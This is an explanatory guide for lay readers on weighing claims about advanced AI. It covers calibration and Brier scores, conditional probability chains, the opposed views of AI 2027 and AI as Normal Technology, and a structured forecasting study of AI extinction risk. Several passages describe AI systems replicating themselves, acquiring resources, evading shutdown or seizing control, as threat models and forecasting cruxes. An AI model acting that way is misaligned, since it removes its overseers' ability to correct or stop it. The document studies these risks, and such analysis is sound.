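# How non-experts can form well-judged views on advanced AI

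## What a non-expert has to judge, and why it is hard

People without technical training now have to hold some view on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Voters, parents, school heads and pension trustees all act on some idea of how fast the technology will advance, what it will do to society and how dangerous it is, even if they have never put that idea into words. The people who know most about AI disagree on all three questions, so nobody can simply look up the answers. A non-expert can still work out what a claim means, who is making it and on what evidence, and how far it should change their view.

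Most of the current debate is about large language models, programs that developers train first to predict the next word of a text and then to carry out tasks. By December 2026 the best of them do research mathematics. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The proof fills about 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a proof, and the Lean community confirmed it within a day, as the Chinese science news site 科学网 reported in *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026). AI systems also operate ordinary software. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for computer use, according to company figures in the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen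 Huang* (2026). Performance is uneven, though. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), described an AI-managed shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, granted staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months.

### The claims and the people who make them

Claims about capability describe what AI systems can do today, and come mostly from the companies that sell those systems and the researchers who test them. Almost everyone makes claims about dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tally of high-profile predictions, marks as missed both Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

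Economists have the most to say about AI's social effects, but their findings can point in opposite directions. 虎嗅网 cited both a European Central Bank survey in which firms that use AI heavily were more likely to add staff and a finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected.

People disagree most sharply about claims of danger. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the Center for AI Safety issued a statement in May 2023, signed by Hinton and others, warning of extinction from AI, and how the UN Secretary-General cited the statement within two weeks as the view of "scientists and experts". The investor Marc Andreessen dismissed such pessimists as naive or self-interested. The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres attacked the optimists and traced their outlook to a political ideology.

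One term that recurs in all these claims is *transformative AI*, which means AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from the foundation Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky set it out in 2016 in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*. The bar is much higher than it sounds. Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition take it for something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) places even AI surveillance that lets authoritarian governments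 permanently suppress dissent well below that bar.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches or beats skilled people at most mental work. Definitions differ, so understanding a forecast requires knowing which one it uses. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, ideally given as probabilities over a range of dates. A claim is *directionally correct* if it is right about which way things will move, or which way a person's view should shift, even if it is wrong about how far.

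### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

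Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, answer the same four (invented) questions about the coming year.

| Question | Outcome | Ana | Squared gap | Ben | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model beats a stated benchmark score | 1 | 60% | 0.16 | 25% | 0.5625 |
| Parliament passes a stated AI law | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| Unemployment passes a stated level | 0 | 10% | 0.01 | 25% | 0.0625 |
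| A stated AI company goes bankrupt | 0 | 10% | 0.01 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.055** | | **0.1875** |

Ben knows only the *base rate*, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. About one question in four of this sort comes out yes. He says 25% every time, and a quarter of the events occur, so he is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide which of the four events to prepare for. Someone who always states the base rate *b* will score *b*(1 − *b*) if events keep occurring at that rate, which here is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. Ana does better because she distinguishes the likely event from the unlikely ones. Four forecasts are too few to tell whether she is calibrated; that takes dozens at each level of probability. A confident mistake makes a score much worse. If Ana had given the benchmark question 0%, that single miss would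 have raised her score to 0.265, worse than Ben's and worse than the 0.25 of a person who says 50% to everything.

A commentator who has predicted every January that transformative AI will not arrive that year has a perfect Brier score so far. But that record gives no information about when the prediction would be wrong.

### Why the judgment is hard

That commentator's record is empty because transformative AI has no precedent. Forecasts of it therefore depend heavily on what the forecaster chooses to compare it with. Karnofsky's 2021 essay *AI Timelines* compared several methods. One used only how long people had been trying to build such AI and how much they had invested, and it gave a 20% chance by 2100. Another estimated when somebody could afford to train a model as big as a human brain, and it gave about 80% by the same year. Both estimates came from his own foundation. Forecasters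 who fit a curve to past data still have to choose the curve. Fisher and Severini give the example of Theodore Modis, a specialist in S-shaped growth curves. He had years of data on internet use when he predicted in 2005 that it would level off at around 72%, but in the United States it now stands near 92%.

There is also no settled profession whose subject is AI's future. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which, as Harford tells it in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), raised the question of what "expert" meant. AI researchers are experts on building AI, which is different from forecasting it. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. She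 also asked when machines would be able to do so in every occupation, which is nearly the same question, and the median answer was 2138. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that many respondents had never thought about the question in those terms and made up an answer on the spot. When Grace repeated the survey in 2022, the median respondent expected AI to play poker at world-championship level in 2027, although it had already done so in 2019.

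Fisher and Severini go further and argue that the disagreement is mostly over non-technical questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological growth speeds up or levels off. This probably overstates the case, since whether a language model could do research mathematics was a technical question and got a technical answer. But their argument explains why people with the same training reach such different views.

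People can agree on everything an AI system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because the term has no settled definition. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was reasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun with Astra, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI has used two definitions, and Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes objections to both from Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney. If AGI means outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, she objects that the threshold depends on what societies choose to pay for. If it means being generally smarter than humans, she asks which humans, and smarter at what. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,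 had recently called AGI an irrelevant marketing term. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had argued in 2023 that AGI already existed, while the AGI pioneer Joscha Bach still reserves the term for a system that learns from far less reading, as Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026).

Measurements have a milder form of the same problem. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of learning in unfamiliar environments, with the testers' standard software. It scored 99.9% when the software preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next.

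Feedback on long-range claims is slow or never comes. Alexander cites Platt's Law, Charles Platt's observation that forecasters tend to put transformative AI about thirty years away. That is close enough to interest an audience, but the forecaster will probably have retired by then. Even when the date arrives, a single result is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose one person gives transformative AI a 10% chance by 2036 and another gives it 40%. If 2036 passes without it, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.16 (lower is better), which makes the first person look far better. But the first gave this outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 60%, so it favours the first by only 1.5 to 1, which is weaker evidence than a weather forecaster gets in a week.

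Many of the people making claims about AGI have a commercial stake. In his post announcing AGI, as printed in Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026), Huang also wrote that more than 100,000 Nvidia processors were behind Astra and that 400,000 were "coming online next". It was his second such declaration of the year, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he based the first on different grounds, the popularity of AI agents. Critics can have a commercial stake too. Alexandre Lebrun, who wants the industry to drop the term AGI, runs AMI Labs, which he founded with the prominent sceptic Yann LeCun to build an alternative to language models. The Taiwanese site 蕃新聞 observed in *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026) that his stance may also help position the firm.

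A speaker's stake in a claim is a reason to check it, but only weak evidence that it is false. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while AI experts and the general public had both expected too little progress. By his reckoning, a reader would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to eighteen months.

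Finally, evidence goes out of date within months. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, a careful primer for policymakers from early 2025, reported that OpenAI expected revenue of $3.7 billion for 2024. By July 2026, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue running at $100 billion a year. CFG had warned readers that details might date. Arguments also go out of date, often only in part. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote that "learning from humans will not lead to better than human performance", and many people took away the looser idea that AI can only repeat what people have already done. The Riemann proof shows that the looser idea is wrong. Acemoglu's claim still stands, because he was writing about tasks for which there is no good information on what the right outcome is, whereas in that kind of mathematics a computer checks each line. A lay reader who knows only the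 looser idea can't tell it apart from his claim.

### Karnofsky on the missing consensus

On climate change, a non-expert can rely on a large body of specialists who have criticised one another's work for decades and broadly agree. In a 2021 essay, Karnofsky asked why AI had no similar body of experts. He estimated a chance of more than 10% of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He wrote that no expert consensus supported or contradicted these estimates, because no field was devoted to the question. It drew on AI, neuroscience, growth economics, history and the philosophy of probability, and no job or credential covered them all. He objected in particular to relying on AI researchers alone, which he compared to asking solar or oil companies to forecast the climate, because they have only part of the relevant knowledge. He also doubted that the work would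 naturally belong in a university department, since it seemed to him closer to predicting an election than to political science.

He then took up a reply for which he had some sympathy: the claims are wild, the people making them are few and much alike, so call back when there is a mature field with a consensus. He gave three reasons against waiting. Transformative AI might come before the field does; if greenhouse emissions had started to rise only recently and climate science did not exist, it would be foolish to wait decades for it to form. Wider attention is also the best way to find the flaw, if there is one, since experts who think an idea silly don't trouble to refute it. And a person who ignores every hypothesis that lacks a consensus is certain never to be early on anything important. He accepted some risk of self-delusion as the price. (He also disclosed an interest, as co-chief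 executive of the foundation behind many of the reports he cited.)

The weak point of his argument is his substitute for consensus. He asks readers to take the hypothesis seriously if they have looked into it as far as is practical and found no flaw beyond the lack of agreement. But people who know little about a subject will miss the flaws in plenty of bad arguments, so finding none means less for a lay reader than it did for him. Fisher and Severini add that his side has a heavy burden of proof, since anyone who expects AGI soon has to assume both that it is feasible and that technological progress will stay exponential. His argument still supports a narrower, useful point, which is that the lack of a consensus is not evidence against a claim if no body of experts exists that could have reached one. In that case, it is a reason to spread probability widely, and it doesn't support a figure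 near zero.

Part of what Karnofsky found lacking in 2021 now exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments), and some forecasters publicly grade their own past predictions. The forecasts that could be graded so far were mostly about things like benchmark scores and revenue a year or two ahead. The first date in Karnofsky's own forecast, 2036, is ten years away.

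### Getting the direction right and getting the number right

A person trying to judge advanced AI can aim for a probability close to what the evidence supports, or aim only to learn whether their current estimate is too high or too low. The second aim is much easier because it only requires evidence that consistently places the answer on one side of that estimate.

Karnofsky's comparison of methods shows how a reader can sometimes revise an estimate without choosing between methods. For transformative AI by 2036, it gave 8% based on the history of effort and investment alone, more than 10% based on the cost of training a brain-sized model, and about 20% based on a survey of researchers. These figures are from 2021 and are no longer a guide to the date. But if they were the only evidence, someone who had put the chance at 1% should move up whichever method is best, and someone at 50% should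 move down. Someone at 12% would have to judge which method is best to know which way to move. For 2100, the same three methods gave 20%, 80% and 70%, so even someone at 50% would have to make that judgment.

Moving an estimate in the right direction improves its expected score even if the new number is wrong, as long as it doesn't overshoot too far. If the true chance of an event is *q* and a person states *p*, their expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² plus *q*(1 − *q*), which no forecaster can avoid. If *q* is 20%, stating 1% adds an avoidable penalty of 0.036, while stating 10% adds only 0.01. The penalty doesn't return to 0.036 until the estimate reaches 39%, so any number between 1% and 39% is better than staying at 1%.

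*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress, is a real example of a forecast that got the direction right but the pace wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own forecasts and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described, a figure they later raised to about 75%. A reader in 2025 who expected little to change would have done well to move towards the scenario without adopting its dates.

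Direction is easier to judge, but people still get it wrong, usually in the way Alexander describes. They hear that AI forecasts are unreliable and conclude that AI will come later than forecast, or sooner, whichever they prefer. Unreliability by itself widens the range of plausible dates on both sides without shifting its middle. Direction also has to be judged separately for each question. Todd found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI in mathematics and coding, but most of the same forecasters had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and as of October 2026 they were right.

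## Breaking the question into parts and finding where experts part ways

"Will AI be a catastrophe or a triumph?" is too big to answer directly, and two people who give opposite answers may agree on most of the underlying issues. It helps to ask a chain of narrower questions instead: how capable AI systems will become, how soon, how widely people will use them, whether people will be able to control them, and what effects will follow.

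In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) splits a view common among people who work on AI safety into three claims. The first is that AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and the third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Each claim combines a direction with a speed, so a reader can accept the direction of all three and still reject the speed of any of them.

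### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a catastrophe needs five things to happen: AI comes to match skilled people at most mental work, it does so by 2050, governments and companies let it make important decisions, people lose control of it, and the loss of control does vast and lasting harm. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance gets about 3%. Neither person holds an extreme view about any single step, but one total is about ten times the other.

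The total also hides where people disagree. A third person who gives four of the steps 90% and the loss of control only 5% gets 3% too, despite disagreeing on every step with the person who said 50% throughout.

Multiplying the chances of each step is correct only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. People often judge each step on its own instead, which can make the answer badly wrong. Suppose a reader thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each of five steps has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step judged alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 3%. The right answer is half of 0.9⁵ plus half of 0.1⁵, which is about 30%. If the first step happens, AI is more likely to be hard to control, and the chance of the second step rises to 82%. An earlier step can also make a later one less likely. If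 AI systems do visible damage early, governments may regulate them more strictly, which reduces the chance of losing control later.

A chain also describes only one route to an outcome. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort AI risks by cause into misuse by people, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human intentions) and systemic effects. Systemic effects, such as a growing concentration of power, can happen without any single AI system misbehaving. If the chain above has a 3% chance and two unrelated routes have 5% and 4%, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − (0.97 × 0.95 × 0.96), or 11.5%.

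A long chain of steps is easy to abuse because each added step lowers the product of their probabilities. Splitting an 80% step in two doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely, so each half needs about 89%. A writer who splits five 80% steps into ten and leaves them all at 80% gets 11% instead of 33% without any new evidence.

### Three camps

*AI 2027*, written mainly by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, forecasts a rapid takeoff. Lifland explained the reasoning in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. When the project began, Kokotajlo thought AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, so companies mainly had to train them for those. Once AI can do the coding at an AI company, research speeds up, which produces better AI, which speeds up research again. In the scenario, it takes about a year to get from automated coding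 to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every mental task. Robots then build factories that build more robots. The United States and China let this happen because each fears losing to the other, and for the same reason the leading company can spare only a few months to make its AI safe.

Lifland is less certain than the scenario suggests. His median for the step from automated coding to superintelligence is two years, but he gives about a 20% chance that it takes more than ten. He also gives a less than 50% chance that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, since keeping humans alive would take very little of its resources.

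Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even major technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal. They argue that a technology's effects on society depend on people and organisations, which change slowly. Software engineering is the best test so far. In a recent online note, Narayanan observed that AI now writes nearly all the code for many teams. These teams still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving humans the work between those tasks. He adds that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, so faster researchers don't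 guarantee faster progress.

A third, looser camp doubts that present methods lead to AGI at all. Its best-known member, Yann LeCun, argues that the text language models learn from holds only a small part of what a child learns by looking and acting. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as a large model gets from its training text. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), an analysis of his podcast interviews, reports that he also expects any superintelligence to emerge gradually, which would leave time for countermeasures. The camp's doubt is about present methods, so its implications for dates depend on how soon somebody finds a better one. A person could consistently agree with LeCun about language models and still expect AGI by 2035.

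All three positions have shifted, though in different ways:

- **Rapid takeoff.** When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had median dates for AGI (the date by which each saw a 50% chance) of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November 2025 these had slipped to 2030, 2035 and 2033. Then they turned round. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved by a similar amount. (An automated coder is AI so useful that an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.)
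- **Normal technology.** In July 2026, Narayanan, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a loop. The exception wasn't new, but it has become more prominent. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, listed the prospects of self-improvement among the things their new research organisation would gather evidence on. They still hold that human and organisational change sets the pace.
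- **Doubt about present methods.** This camp has no joint forecast to track. But now that language models do research mathematics, anyone who placed their limit there has to place it somewhere else, such as the physical world or learning from little experience.

### What the first two camps agree on

In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and others spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which the first two camps strongly disagreed. They found none, and their surprise led to a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk that November.

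The key term in the statement is "strong AGI", which the signatories define roughly as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. Both camps agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that if somebody developed and deployed it within ten years, the result would not be normal at all. They disagree about whether that will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory alone, because it would require feedback from the real world, which limits the pace of development. *AI 2027* argues that automated research will produce it.

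Both camps expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but said they wouldn't be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029. They agree that alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with human values, is unsolved, that current AI should not control critical systems, and that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous. They disagree about how to keep AI under control. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project had already rejected the ideas that other controls are enough without alignment, that advanced AI will spread slowly, and that AI progress has strict speed limits.

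Both camps expected that AI systems in early 2029 would still be unable to "independently discover new science". The Riemann proof is hard to reconcile with that, although a mathematician also worked on it, so it was not strictly independent, and mathematics is only one field. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in his newsletter *AI #196* that further proofs were coming "fast and furious", so the expectation now looks too cautious for mathematics. Agreement between opponents is good evidence that a claim doesn't depend on either side's bias, but both sides can still make the same mistake.

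### Eight weeks of structured argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on the risk of extinction from AI, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The study included 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, recruited partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued on a forum and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31.

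The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, left fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates credited how governments and the public had reacted to the newly released GPT-4. At the end, the two medians still differed by a factor of more than 160.

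Misunderstanding explains little of this disagreement. In a closing survey, each side's list of the other's best arguments largely matched the other side's own list. The study's more detailed questions show that the two sides' reasoning diverges after the first step. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics and slow adoption, and they thought that killing every human would be very hard.

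The wording of the question mattered a great deal too. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. A reader who sees only "20% against 0.12%" would never guess it. (The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, so neither figure shows what experts in general believe.)

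Sceptics also argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while a concerned participant argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive. The choice of which outcome to split into steps can change the estimate. If catastrophe needs five steps at 80% each, its chance is 33%, but if survival needs five such steps, the chance of catastrophe is 67%. A reader who has built a chain for one outcome should build another for its opposite and check that the two probabilities add up to 100%.

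The study also includes a real example of a forgotten route to extinction, which is people misusing AI. The sceptics' median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 0.02% from AI that intended it, 0.01% from AI that caused it by accident, and 0.03% from people misusing AI. Even a conclusive argument that AI will never turn on its makers would therefore leave about half of the sceptics' own estimated risk in place.

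### How much a crux should move a belief

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change the mind of at least one side. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 candidates, nearly all to be settled by 2030, and collected forecasts on the most promising ones. They wanted questions whose answers would change people's views a lot on average, with each possible change weighted by its probability.

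Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an invented forecaster called Alice. She gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her 20% to 28%. Her estimate for the other case follows from these numbers, because her two possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average out to what she believes now:

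(20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65 = 15.7%

So Alice has a 35% chance of moving up 8 points and a 65% chance of moving down 4.3 points. Her expected movement in either direction is 0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3, or 5.6 points.

The study itself uses a logarithmic scale, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. On this scale, a move from *p* to *q* counts as *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). With base-10 logarithms, Alice's possible rise counts as 0.0080 and her possible fall as 0.0027, which gives a weighted average of 0.0045. Finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to her. This question is worth about 2% of that, which is on a par with the concerned group's best questions.

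The averaging rule also limits how much a confident person can expect their estimate to change. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, see more than a 10% chance of later moving above 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already contributes 0.1% to the average. Sceptics who say that no likely event before 2030 would move them much may be applying the rule correctly.

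A question can also bring two people closer together. The best one the study found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. In one typical pair, Blake, a sceptic, started at 0.2% and would hardly move either way, while Yael, who was concerned, started at 22.9% and would move to 30.5% on a yes or 19.4% on a no. Their gap of 22.7 points would therefore widen to 30.3 or narrow to 19.2. Taking 22% as their combined chance of a yes, the expected gap is 21.7 points, about one point less than before. Most of that reduction comes from Yael becoming less concerned if the answer is no.

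The table gives each group's median answers from 2023 for five of the questions, with the concerned group first and the sceptics second.

| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Chance of yes | Risk of catastrophe if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% |
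| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 1.3% | 23.4% / 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 23.8% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% | 25% / 0.1% |

These conditional estimates are shaky. If the answer to the question about deadly events turned out to be yes, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 37% when participants spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a version of it.

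The mathematics question has moved the most since 2023. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis very probably settles it as a yes, more than three years early and against the expectations of both groups. Such a result can be important for judging what AI can do, but by both groups' own account it should hardly change their views on catastrophe. The sceptics' estimate of the risk would rise by 0.02 percentage points, and the concerned group would be slightly less worried than after a no.

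The question about alignment researchers, the most informative one for the concerned group, seems to be heading towards no. One of the five, Paul Christiano, used a podcast interview in November 2026 to warn about how fast AI might advance, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). But he is only one of the five, and a person can expect faster progress without changing their estimate of the danger. Neither answer would change the sceptics' views. Their most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, so each group mainly trusted people like itself. The METR question stays open until the end of 2030 unless evaluators report all three abilities sooner, and a lay reader can follow it in METR's published reports.

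### Facts, causes, definitions and values

Looking for a crux makes sense only if evidence can settle the disagreement, but people can disagree about definitions or values as easily as about facts. To measure which kind of disagreement is most common, Koçak and colleagues studied 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast recorded between 2018 and 2026. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI's risks into conclusions and the premises behind them. The models then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments on the same topic and identified the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the others were settled.

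| Root of the disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 33.4% |

The remaining disagreements are about definitions. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether its abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. By contrast, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute the evidence from Eugenia Kuyda, who builds AI companions, that they reduce loneliness. He doubts that relief from an artificial partner is what people were looking for.

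Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and this podcast favours technical talk, so values may come up less often. The models also had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which suggests the extraction was reliable, but sorting disagreements into types takes further judgment. The result agrees with the Forecasting Research Institute's study, in which people had months to bring up any clash of values and mostly argued about causes and forecasts. This is fairly good news for lay readers, because evidence can bear on most of the dispute about existential risk.

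Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests that they also disagree because many don't know the arguments. Only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, one of the central arguments for expecting danger, which holds that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means to them, such as gaining resources and staying switched on. The experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Those least familiar with the concepts were also the least worried. Even so, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

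People who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger, so the correlation doesn't show that the unworried would worry if they read more. The adversarial collaboration came closer to testing this. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and could state the case for danger well, but their views barely changed. Unfamiliarity probably explains why some AI researchers dismiss the subject, but it probably explains much less of the disagreement among well-read people. Readers still have good reason to check whether an expert who rejects an argument can describe it.

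### Comparing two opposed essays

These studies used forecasters and language models, but a lay reader can do much of the same work by hand for any two essays. The example here is *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*.

1. **Write each conclusion as one sentence with a date and a checkable outcome, and see whether both could be true.** Koçak and colleagues found that opposed conclusions about existential risk contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, but those about relationships in only 26%. The two example essays do conflict. One describes superintelligence within a few years and a transformed world soon after, and the other describes change at the pace of electricity.

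2. **Note each writer's answer to the five questions in the chain.** Where a writer gives none, work out what the conclusion requires. Unstated premises deserve extra care, because speakers in the podcast study left about 40% of their values and definitions unstated, against under 10% of their facts.

3. **Find the first link where the writers part, and ask which later disagreements would disappear if they agreed on it.** The authors in the example agree about benchmarks and about what strong AGI would do. They part over whether AI companies can reach it by automating their own research, and much of their dispute about dates and jobs follows from that.

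4. **Decide what kind of disagreement it is.** If it concerns a present fact, look it up. If it is a forecast, write down the date and wait. A dispute about causes calls for a test or a past case, such as Narayanan's software engineers. If it might be about a definition, replace the disputed word with a description and see whether anything is left to argue about. If it is about values, evidence won't settle it, and the reader has to choose.

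5. **Put your own probabilities on the chain.** Make each one assume the steps before it, add the other routes to the same outcome, and then build the chain for the opposite outcome as a check.

6. **Turn the main disagreement into a crux and calculate what it is worth.** Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that AI will have transformed society by 2036, and a 40% chance that AI companies will fully automate their research by 2030. If they do, the reader would go up to 60%. If they don't, the estimate has to fall to (30 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 10%. The expected movement is 24 points, more than four times Alice's, so this question is well worth following. The sum also catches inconsistent beliefs. If the reader had said 80% instead of 60%, the automated case alone would contribute 0.4 × 80, or 32 points, to a total that is supposed to be 30, and at least one of the three numbers would have to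 change.

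## Checking a factual claim about AI

Some disagreements about AI depend on a present fact, such as what a model scored or what a company earned. Most people learn such facts third-hand, so checking them takes care. In November 2026, the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan published the article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal took the claim from the business news site The Information, which was reporting on work by METR, a testing organisation. A reader can check a claim like this in five steps, without technical training.

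1. **Find the first source.** Follow the links, or search for the named organisation, until you reach the people who did the measuring. Here that means METR's own post, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The title goes on "and are getting harder to measure", a warning missing from the headline.
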